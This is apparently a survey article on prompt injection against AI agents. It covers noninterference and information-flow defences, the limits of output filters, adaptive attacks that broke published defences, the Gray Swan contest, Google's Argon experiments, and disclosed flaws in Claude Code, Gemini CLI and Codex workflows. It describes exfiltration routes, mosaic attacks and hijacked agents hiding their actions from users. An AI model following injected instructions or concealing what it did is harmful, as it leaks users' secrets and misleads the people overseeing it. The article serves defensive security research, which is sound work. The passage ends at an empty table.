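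The usual fix is to have the program carry out each request with only the requester's permissions. In the mailbox example, the assistant is the deputy. It has the employee's permission to search and send mail, and it uses that permission on behalf of the stranger who wrote the proposal. The fix would require the harness to identify who asked for each action. The model's output doesn't show this, because a call to the send tool looks the same whether the employee's request or the hidden passage produced it. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

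The cautious response is to assume that anything the model has read may have caused its next action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds this assumption into its account of agents. Every piece of data carries a label, and the model's output counts as untrusted if any of the text it was working from was untrusted. This rule is often too pessimistic, since most documents contain no attack, but the harness can apply it without interpreting the document.

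### Harmful results from harmless pieces

If the model may be hijacked, a provider can still try to catch the results with a guardrail on its output. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) explain why this has limits too. Their main example is a user who wants ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Without ever asking for ransomware, the user requests pieces of code that all have honest uses, each in a separate conversation, and then puts them together. A filter that checks each answer separately would find no ransomware to block, and blocking the pieces would also affect the many programmers who want them for other reasons.

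Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that check what an answer means. If a model will put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, any harmless-looking answer might be a harmful one in code, so a filter that checks only the answer must block everything or nothing. The problem is less severe in practice. Models make mistakes with complicated codes, although access to programming tools helps them, and a filter can treat anything that looks encoded as suspicious if the provider is willing to annoy some honest users. The "mosaic attack", in which a user assembles an answer from pieces, also requires the user to know how the pieces fit together.

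Their argument concerns jailbreaks, but much of it applies to hijacked agents, since the lethal trifecta also combines abilities that are harmless separately. Dongol gives a formal example in which a summarising agent leaks an account number if it can both read an inbox and fetch web pages, but not if it can do only one of these. A guardrail for agents therefore has to assess sequences of actions. It has an advantage over a chat filter because every action in a session passes through the harness in order, but the advantage is smaller if the attacker spreads the steps over several sessions.

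Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the matter as a security problem, using access controls and monitoring users. In the mailbox example, a filter that searches outgoing messages for confidential passages will miss an encoded one. But the rule against sending anything outside the company will still stop it, because that rule checks only the address.

### A guaranteed system around an unreliable model

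That rule is a small example of the main reply to the structural argument, which is that a system can have guarantees that its model lacks. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude products in which software outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead. Rescorla's advice to treat the model as hostile rests on the same idea, since he says nobody knows how to secure agents completely.

Noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, makes the idea exact. For prompt injection, it means that changing only the untrusted text must not change which privileged actions the product takes. Let t stand for everything trusted, including the user's request, and u for the untrusted text. Let A(t, u) be the list of privileged actions, such as sending mail or paying money, together with their details. The product satisfies noninterference if, for every t and every pair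 of untrusted texts u and u′,

A(t, u) = A(t, u′)

If the model's output is partly random, the probabilities of the actions must be equal. The matching requirement for secrets is that changing the user's private data must not change anything an attacker can observe.

The mailbox assistant could satisfy the condition if the harness fixed the list of actions before opening the proposal. The harness would derive three steps from the employee's request: open the document, summarise it and show the summary. The assistant would then send nothing, whatever the document contained. The hidden passage could still make the summary false, because showing text to the user doesn't count as a privileged action here, and an employee who acted on a false summary could do real damage.

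Proofs of this kind exist for more than toy cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs in which the model writes code and the harness runs it. Proof-checking software verified the result. Untrusted text can still affect whether a program finishes, and the theorem can protect only what somebody has labelled correctly.

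Such guarantees also restrict what the product can do. Dongol proves that an agent leaks nothing extra if, once it first reads untrusted text, the harness permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes, among other things, that the plan is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the ordinary loop of model and harness, in which the model chooses each step as it goes. Dongol also points out that a monitor that refuses every action meets this guarantee trivially, so whether the agent can still do its job has to be checked separately.

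### When the task depends on untrusted text

Some jobs are impossible under full noninterference. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the amount stated on an invoice that arrived by email. The user wants untrusted text, the invoice, to determine a privileged action, the payment. Under full noninterference, the agent would have to pay the same amount whatever figure was on the invoice.

Costa and colleagues call full noninterference for secrets "too restrictive" because it would more or less forbid an agent to write anything public after reading anything private. Their way of protecting actions still lets the agent use untrusted content. The harness keeps that content in a named variable, and the planning model refers to the variable without reading it. For the invoice, the plan could be to pay the supplier already on file whatever amount the variable holds. A hidden instruction could then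 change the amount but not the recipient or the number of payments. A spending cap or a comparison with the original order would limit what an attacker could gain by changing the amount.

This doesn't work when the choice of action depends on the text. An agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list has to read the list to know which tools it needs. Costa and colleagues have a separate model without tools read such content and return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer gives the untrusted text at most one bit of influence. This restricts an attacker who wants to steal the contents of a mailbox, but it doesn't restrict a job applicant with a doctored CV, who needs only a yes.

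Dongol relaxes the version of noninterference for secrets differently, by comparing the agent with an identical one that never obeys injected text. The agent leaks only if it reveals something the second agent never could. A calendar assistant passes this test even if it tells anyone who requests a meeting when its owner is free, which noninterference would forbid. But the test covers only leaks, so it wouldn't detect an overpaid invoice.

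In the hardest cases, the untrusted text contains no instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real. They prove that an agent which sees the same evidence in the honest case and the fraudulent one must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability p and turns down the honest traveller with probability 1 − p, and no training can reduce both error rates. In their tests, two filters made by Meta did about as well as guessing at distinguishing emails that claimed prior authorisation from emails that made an ordinary request. The filters saw only the email, which was not enough to show whether the user had authorised anything.

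A human clerk who had only the email would face the same choice, and would telephone the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that such checks can remove the ambiguity, and their theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable cases will always remain. They expect these cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because an attacker can invent any sort of claim and each check covers only some sorts.

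## What controlled attacks and public contests show

The structural argument doesn't show how hard it is to find a successful injection. Researchers test this by attacking models and guardrails in simulated offices, banks and code repositories. Their success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, sometimes for the same model, depending on who attacked, what the attacker could see and how many attempts the attacker made.

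### Twelve defences in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues changed expectations by breaking all twelve of the published defences they tested. Existing attack methods were enough once they adapted them to each defence. Depending on the defence, the attacker was an algorithm with access to the model's internals, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a language model that repeatedly altered the most successful texts so far, or a crowd of more than 500 people in an online contest.

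Some of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, static attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the mutating attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training models on examples of injections did no better. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way, the success rate rose from 2% for static attacks to 96% for the mutating attacker. Attacks got past three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, did best, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

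A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the document but without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the document must have prompted them, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Tests against attackers who don't know how a defence works can therefore overstate its strength.

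On a selected subset of cases, the human contestants succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. The comparison favours the humans because they needed only one success among several hundred people.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would never see. The study tested whether each defence could fail, but did not measure how much effort that took. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of commodity processors can break it in a day. That is a fair standard for a published claim of robustness. A company deciding whether to buy a filter would still want to know whether it lengthens an attack from a few minutes to a day, and they agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

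The work has since appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. The conference lists authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so much of the best evidence against relying on these defences comes from the providers' own employees.

Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had also set a precedent in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, where they broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. The designers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but not thoroughly enough. A designer's own adaptive test is better evidence than a static one, but it is still weak until someone with no stake in the defence has also attacked the defence.

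### Filters against a cheaper attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that few criminals have the resources or information used to get the 2025 results. It tested ten defences against a much more modest attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and learns only how often an injection worked. The attacker uses a language model to review the attempts so far, guess why they failed and write a new one, with six rounds for each target. The attacker also has to find one text that works on several users with different requests, as someone who plants an injection in a public hotel review would.

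PIGuard stopped every static attack in these tests. When it protected an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, the adaptive attacker raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Nasr and colleagues found a rate of 71% for the same classifier under adaptive attack. The attackers' information and the models behind the filter both differed, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. In the GPT-4o-mini tests, the adaptive attacker also raised the success rate against two other filters, from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% for ProtectAI.

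Ma and colleagues also found that a low attack success rate can have little to do with the defence. The static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so any product tested on that model would appear highly effective. A vendor's figure for a filter is of little use unless readers also have the figure for the same model without it.

With the PIGuard and ProtectAI filters, the agent also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless content that it needed. Some of the defences that restrict the agent's actions resisted attacks better, though several of these also made the agent less useful.

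The success rate of attacks depended heavily on how the user worded the request. Some requests spell out everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others leave a detail to a document ("pay the bill in this file") or let the document determine the whole action ("do everything on my to-do list"). With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request spelled everything out and 54.2% when it left the action open. If the user has told the agent to do whatever a list contains, a malicious entry can look like any other, which gives a filter trained to spot suspicious commands nothing to detect. Many people want agents to handle such open-ended requests, so a benchmark made up of precise requests would understate their risk.

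The gap between static and adaptive test results varies a lot. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven defences and an undefended model, using the most successful static and adaptive attacks against each. On Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, the static attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40, which He and colleagues drew from cases already known to be vulnerable. That choice may explain some of the gap, so its size is unreliable, although its direction agrees with the other experiments.

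### The filter that recorded no leaks

In one experiment, a simple filter seems to have succeeded where every other defense failed. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's system prompt. The attacker was the user, so this was direct injection, with no poisoned document. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, revising the messages that had come closest to succeeding. It made more than 20,000 attempts across nine configurations.

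All the defences that relied on instructions to the model eventually failed, as did a screen on incoming messages, although most of the defences had seemed adequate after 25 rounds. The screen failed at round 39 and a set of strict security rules at round 49. Placing the rules at both the start and the end of the prompt worked until round 277. In each case the attacker obtained almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything in a single round. A short test would have missed this, and an operator who saw only a steady run of failed attempts would have had no warning.

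The exception was an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code, rather than the model, must enforce security boundaries.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but the perfect score is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked only for exact matches with the protected text. If the chatbot had spelled out a password letter by letter or put it into a simple code, the filter would have let it through and the counter would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The zero therefore shows that the filter reliably blocks verbatim copies, much as a programmer would expect. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends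 the company's product.

When the same researchers combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single complete secret scores 0.30. The attacker never obtained an exact copy of any secret. Defences that fail separately may therefore protect quite well together, at least against 5,000 attempts. This doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, who got past combined filters, because their attackers had more information.

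Deep and colleagues also attacked three undefended models with the providers' default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, which contained all three secrets. But each model attacked itself, so Claude's slower result could mean that it is a better defender, a worse attacker or both. In any case, a model can't disclose a password it has never received, so developers should keep passwords out of prompts.

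### The Gray Swan contest

Public contests can draw more people to devise attacks than most laboratories could afford to hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, competing for a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan ran the contest, and several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it.

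The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In every scenario, the attacker had to conceal the attack, so that the agent's final message to the user gave no sign of it. Earlier benchmarks mostly ignored concealment, although a theft does more damage when nobody notices it.

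Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with at least some successes against every model. Attacks worked least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The contest hid the models' names, so the models' reputations are unlikely to explain the difference. The prize money comes to less than $5 per successful attack, although contestants may also have been competing for reputation or fun.

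The published rates divide successes by all attempts, including quick experiments that contestants never submitted for judging. Overall, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but contestants still broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario. For a customer who expects a persistent attacker, the number of scenarios in which a model failed matters more than the share of attempts that succeeded, because such an attacker needs only one success.

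Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers can therefore develop attacks against the most resistant model and expect many of them to work on weaker ones. A single template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One contestant supplied every version of it, so thousands of attacks may draw on only a few effective ideas.

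Replays also showed that the models respond inconsistently. Attacks that had succeeded often failed when repeated word for word against the same model, although those on the more resistant models worked again in at least half the cases. The contest tested each attack only once per model, so some attacks it counted as failures might have worked on another try.

Several conditions made the contest easier than a real attack. Contestants saw the conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked providers to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. This seems right for an attacker who gets only one turn, but the contest excluded attacks over several turns, which might do better.

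Newer models do much better on attacks from the contest. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16%. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude were failing against under 1% of attacks carried over from the contest. This probably also explains the 0.7% that Google reported for Gemini 4 Argon without giving the number of attempts.

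The improvement is real, but these later scores come from static tests, which replay attacks that contestants wrote for other, mostly older models and could not revise for the new ones. Gray Swan also gives each participating provider the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. A provider that trains on those attacks, or on similar ones, should do well on a test that replays them. A score under 1% is therefore good evidence that the known attacks have stopped working, but much weaker evidence that new attacks would fail.

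### Three figures for Gemini 4 Argon

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out what those scores didn't capture. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated purposes. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session, and the injected text is meant to make the agent record blood pressure readings in a health tracker. The attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with essentially the right values.

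Their attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test up to 20 texts, for a maximum of 320 in total. The agents post notes for their teammates, read summaries of the other teams' notes and check a ranking of the best attempts so far. They also start with a library of strategies that worked on an older Gemini model. After each test, an agent learns how close the text came to success, which helps it improve texts that nearly worked.

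The table shows in how many of 100 scenarios each model eventually failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon are the attackers. A query is one test of a text on the defending model. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Defending model | 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Argon attacks, 150 queries | Argon attacks, up to 320 queries |
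|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

The table gives three different figures for Argon, although the model and its settings were the same each time. When Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted injection in every scenario. Using Argon, a more capable model, as the attacker with the same number of queries produced 13 failures. More than doubling the number of queries added 21 more, bringing the total to a third of the scenarios. Argon's provider could accurately quote the first result, and a critic could just as accurately quote the last.

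Argon did not have a zero failure rate in every run. In a separate run with the 3.8 Flash attacker, it failed about 1% of the time, and when Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 ran the attack, it failed about 3% of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Attackers did better when they could read the defending model's reasoning. The 3.8 Flash attacker broke Argon in no scenarios when the reasoning was hidden and in eight when it was visible. Users of some products like to see the model's reasoning because it helps them check its work, but it would also show an attacker with a subscription why an attempt had failed.

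### What the Argon test leaves out

The scenarios are synthetic, with tools and requests generated by Gemini. Real mailboxes and code repositories are longer and messier, and it is hard to know whether this difference made the attacks easier. Dziemian and colleagues got their lowest attack success rate in coding scenarios, which they had built from real working sessions. They suspect that models resist attacks better in settings that resemble their training.

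The attackers' goals were also harmless. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test only whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source. A model that would otherwise follow injected instructions might refuse to send a password to a stranger because the request looks like theft. Their reasoning is sound, and an attacker may be able to combine harmless steps into something harmful. But customers mostly fear theft and destruction, and a model that refuses to help with those for any reason is safer than the table suggests. On the other hand, the injected actions had nothing to do with the user's request, which should have made them easier to notice than the contest's marketing email.

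The most important omission is that Google's other defences were off, so its products might have stopped many of the 34 successful attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues ran one test with the outer defences on, against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google's cloud service supplies it. GLM-5.3, as the attacker, succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using at most 25 queries per scenario. An existing attack program succeeded in two. In the main experiment, GLM-5.3 had broken the unprotected 3.6 Flash in about 89% of scenarios. Google's outer defences may not account for the whole difference, because the attacker also had a sixth as many queries in this test and the AgentDojo goals are openly malicious. The result suggests that the complete service is much harder to attack than the bare model, but it doesn't show by how much. It also shows that a modest attack can still get through.

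Real attackers also can't send 320 emails to one employee and read a score after each. They could, however, buy the same product, test emails on their own account and send the victim only the text that worked. That text might still fail, because the victim's mailbox and request would be different and because models respond inconsistently. But Ma and colleagues obtained their results with texts that had to work for several users, so an attacker can prepare for some of the differences between accounts and requests.

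### Training against an automated attacker

Providers now use automated attackers to improve their models as well as to test them. The simplest method is to collect known injections and train the model to ignore them. Meta SecAlign and two similar defences took roughly this approach, and Nasr and colleagues broke all three. They note that in image recognition, where researchers have studied the problem for longer, training made models meaningfully robust only when an attacker kept generating new attacks throughout the process. Even then, the models resisted only the kinds of attack that the attacker could generate.

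OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it rewards for successful injections, in what Kurakin and colleagues call self-play, a term from programs that learn chess by playing against themselves. As the defending model improves, the attacker must find new attacks to earn its reward, so neither side can rely on one method for long.

The measured gain depends on the source of the attacks. According to OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, failures against GPT-Red fell about eighteenfold. On attacks from Gray Swan's contests, failures fell only about threefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The smaller gain is the better guide to what a customer can expect, because GPT-Red didn't generate those attacks. It may still overstate GPT-Red's effect, since OpenAI changed many other things between the two models.

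One reason for the difference may be that automated attackers become repetitive. Kurakin and colleagues say that attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce little variety. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on injections from such an attacker, which had settled on two templates, the model learned to resist those templates. But its failure rate on a family of attacks it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A developer who tested only with the original attacker would have thought the model much safer.

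He and colleagues tried to fix this by also rewarding the attacker for strategies that its earlier attacks didn't cover. Over five phases of training with this reward, the defending model's failure rate on unseen attacks fell from 50% to 20%. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. Because the two runs started at such different rates, the fairest comparison is between their final rates, where the advantage is only five percentage points.

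They also trained the model to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. This check may help more than a larger collection of attacks, because attackers can reword their own text endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. In the finished system, each of six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models. However, He and colleagues were testing their own defence, and Tramer and colleagues broke 13 defences whose designers had also tried to test them adaptively. The check is also least useful when the request leaves the action open, as in the to-do list, because almost any action seems to follow from it.

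### Whether attack or defence is improving faster

Models have become harder to hijack since 2025. That year, Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they tried. A year later, the swarm of agents running on Argon needed hundreds of queries to break Argon itself in a third of the scenarios. An attacker who copies an old injection from the internet will probably fail against the best current models.

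But the attackers are language models too, and they improve for the same reasons. The Argon experiments allow a rough comparison, because Kurakin and colleagues set four Gemini models against one another. When each model attacked a copy of itself with 150 queries, the defending copy failed in 83 of the 100 scenarios for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18 for 3.7 Flash, 27 for 3.8 Flash and 13 for Argon. These figures would have stayed about the same if attack and defence had improved equally, but they fell sharply after 3.6 Flash and have changed less since, so defence gained ground overall in this family of models. Part of that gain may come from comparing Argon, Google's most capable model, with models from its cheaper Flash line.

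Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at injection also tend to be better at other kinds of hacking. They compared five models' success as attackers with their scores on a test of exploiting software flaws. The best attacker, Argon, also had by far the highest test score, but the pattern is weak among the other four. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the test and Kimi K3 only 32.2%, yet they broke Argon about equally often. The evidence for the link therefore comes mostly from one model, although a much more capable model would probably be better at writing injections.

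Attackers can also use what they learn from one victim against the next. With 3.8 Flash defending, Argon succeeded in about 65 of the 100 scenarios when its library of strategies stayed fixed. It succeeded in 95 when it started with an empty library and added each successful strategy. Criminals who share what works would have a similar advantage.

The choice of model matters a great deal. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in at least 93 scenarios against every attacker in the table, even though they do well on ordinary tests of ability. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's ability and its resistance to injection. A developer who chooses a model by its coding scores could end up with one that almost any competent attacker can hijack.

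A released model also becomes easier to attack over time, because its defences stay the same while attackers get access to better models. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in 18 scenarios when a copy of itself attacked and in 69 when Argon did, though 3.7 Flash had not changed between the tests. A customer who keeps an agent on the same model for a year should therefore expect its real resistance to injection to be lower at the end than the system card reported at the start.

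## Flaws that researchers found in products on sale

In the Argon experiments Google's outer defences were off, and the organisers of the Gray Swan contest asked providers to switch off their filters too. Researchers who attack a product on sale, however, have to deal with the model, the harness and the connections together, often in the settings that the provider chose. When they succeed, the result is usually a fault in a named product that others can check, rather than a success rate.

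### From private report to public record

Software companies had a routine for handling flaws long before language models. A researcher reports the flaw privately, and the company reproduces it, prepares a fix and publishes an advisory that explains the flaw and lists the affected versions. If the company does nothing, researchers commonly publish the flaw after 90 days. Many flaws also receive a number in CVE, a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE, so that everyone can identify them the same way. MITRE lets other organisations, including software companies, assign these numbers.

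CVE-2026-54316 was a flaw in Claude Code. The tool could, without asking the user, fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models. An attacker who had already planted instructions in text the agent read could use those requests to steal files or credentials, because the requests changed download counts that the attacker could read. Version 2.1.163 fixed this. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the report reached Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for bug reports, and Anthropic published its advisory on 13 June 2026. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Claude Code* (2026), followed ten days later. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation.

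The entry also has a severity score of 6.0 out of 10, or "medium". Assessors calculate these scores from a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack works over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage it would do. The questions don't cover how often a model would follow the planted text. For this flaw, the assessors counted a serious loss of confidential data but no effect on other systems, which seems too lenient because a thief may be able to use a stolen credential to change other systems.

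A reported flaw gets fixed only if the company responds. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes flaws that Rein Security reported to a large retailer on 13 March 2026. Rein says that an attacker could run code in the assistant's backend through the same app that shoppers use. The retailer had not fixed the flaws by 16 July, 125 days after the report. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so shoppers can't know which assistant to avoid.

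### Why many prompt injections get no number

A CVE entry normally lists the versions that have a flaw and the version that removes it. Often no version fully removes a prompt injection flaw. The provider may retrain the model so that an attack works one time in a hundred instead of one time in ten, but it can't honestly list the new model as fixed. Many AI products also run on the provider's servers, so customers have nothing to install. This gives providers a reason to omit the CVE number, though Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which it fixed on its servers.

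A company may not regard what researchers find as a flaw it needs to fix. In 2025 researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA showed that a malicious dependency (outside code that a project relies on) could hijack OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The developer asked only for a new greeting message, but Codex also inserted a five-minute delay and left it out of its summary of the changes. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI declined to change anything because the attack "does not significantly elevate risk" beyond what a malicious dependency can already do. The researchers thought this was fair. OpenAI's answer is reasonable about the delay, but an ordinary malicious package doesn't also make a coding assistant hide the evidence from reviewers.

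Companies sometimes accept a finding but publish nothing about it. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* covers an attack by the researcher Aonan Guan on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid him a bounty, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so customers still using an older version got no notice to replace it.

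The numbered flaws are therefore skewed towards faults in the harness, which fit the catalogue well because a programmer can correct them in a particular version. A model's tendency to be misled by a stranger's email fits it badly. The entry for CVE-2026-54316, for example, treats an overly generous list of approved websites as the fault and mentions injected text only as something the attacker needs first.

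### Three coding agents on their makers' own repositories

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, builds AI agents that test customers' systems by attacking them. In 2026 he tried the same techniques on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies use their agents in automated jobs on their own public GitHub repositories. A job can start when somebody submits an issue (a bug report or request), which anyone with a GitHub account can do. The job holds credentials, and no person approves each step.

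Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* says that the researcher attacked the vendors' default configurations. For Google's Gemini CLI, he used the security settings that Google recommends for jobs that process untrusted text. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that none of the companies could blame a customer's settings.

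Meged got past the defences of Anthropic's product, Claude Code Action, three times. The product ran proposed commands through 23 checks, but the checks treated an option on one permitted command as harmless text, while the command treated it as a program to run. This let Meged run code of his choice and steal credentials. Anthropic then removed the agent's general access to commands, but the product still automatically approved commands that only read data. Meged used these to read secret files, and got the contents out through output that the workflow published. In his talk at the Black Hat security conference, he said that Anthropic had at first considered the file reading outside its threat model. After Anthropic blocked the leak through published output, he got the data out through the Hugging Face download counts.

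The researcher told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported, but also showed him where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of careless work, and the company paid him in every round. He complains that a bounty for each bug lets a company treat every finding as isolated and regard the matter as closed, even when the same researcher keeps exploiting the same weakness.

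Google rated his finding 10.0, the maximum. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory in a database of flaws in open-source software, dated 24 April, describes two faults. In unattended jobs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, so a stranger who submitted code could include settings that ran commands. In the mode that approves every tool call, it also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, although Google had recommended a strict list of this kind for jobs that sort issues submitted by strangers.

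Version 0.39.1 enforces the list and requires the operator to mark a folder as trusted. Google warned that some customers' workflows would fail until they changed their settings, and its willingness to cause that disruption suggests that it took the problem seriously. The advisory's language is milder than its severity score. It calls the old behaviour "potentially risky" and says that only unattended use is affected, although that includes every Gemini CLI job on GitHub. It credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Witts also reports that the agent could look in the process that started it and recover secrets that Google had removed from its view. The advisory doesn't mention this fault.

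Even a flaw with the top score had no CVE number in OSV's copy of the advisory, which was last changed on 5 May. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the same advisory with the number CVE-2026-12537.

OpenAI's job ran Codex twice in one shared folder. The first run, which handled the stranger's text, had few permissions, and the second had more. Meged got the first run to write to AGENTS.md, a file that Codex reads for standing instructions, and the second run then loaded his text as trusted instructions. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. He warns that customers who built similar workflows may still be vulnerable because OpenAI's changes to its own repository don't update theirs.

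### Whether injection was the flaw

Meged says that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities were in the harness's decisions about what to trust. One part of the product approves a command because it looks read-only, and another publishes the result by default. Either decision is defensible alone, but together they expose a secret publicly. He recommends that the harness check again when something uses the result, instead of relying on a label from an earlier stage.

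The fixes support him, because all three companies changed software or workflows and none needed a new model. A second report from the conference, *Black Hat 2026* (2026), says that Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point disclosed eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, after a year of research. They also blamed the framework rather than the injection. However, both teams were looking for software flaws, and both work for companies that sell security products.

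"Just the delivery mechanism" also understates the model's role. Each of Meged's thefts required the model to follow a stranger's instructions, and neither Underhill nor Witts gives the share of attempts in which it did. A model that refused would have stopped all the thefts, but the contest results show that providers can't rely on a model to refuse every time, so Meged is right about where to make the repair.

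### Bugs, design errors and deceived models

Flaws fall into three groups according to what would remove them. In an ordinary software bug, the code doesn't do what its designers intended, and correcting the code removes the flaw. In a harness design error, the code works as intended, but the rule behind it is unsafe once an attacker can influence the model. The provider has to change the rule, and customers may lose a convenience. In model-level deception, the model follows instructions in a stranger's text and uses access it is supposed to have, and no known correction removes this flaw completely.

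| Product | What an attacker could do | Fix or disclosure | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|
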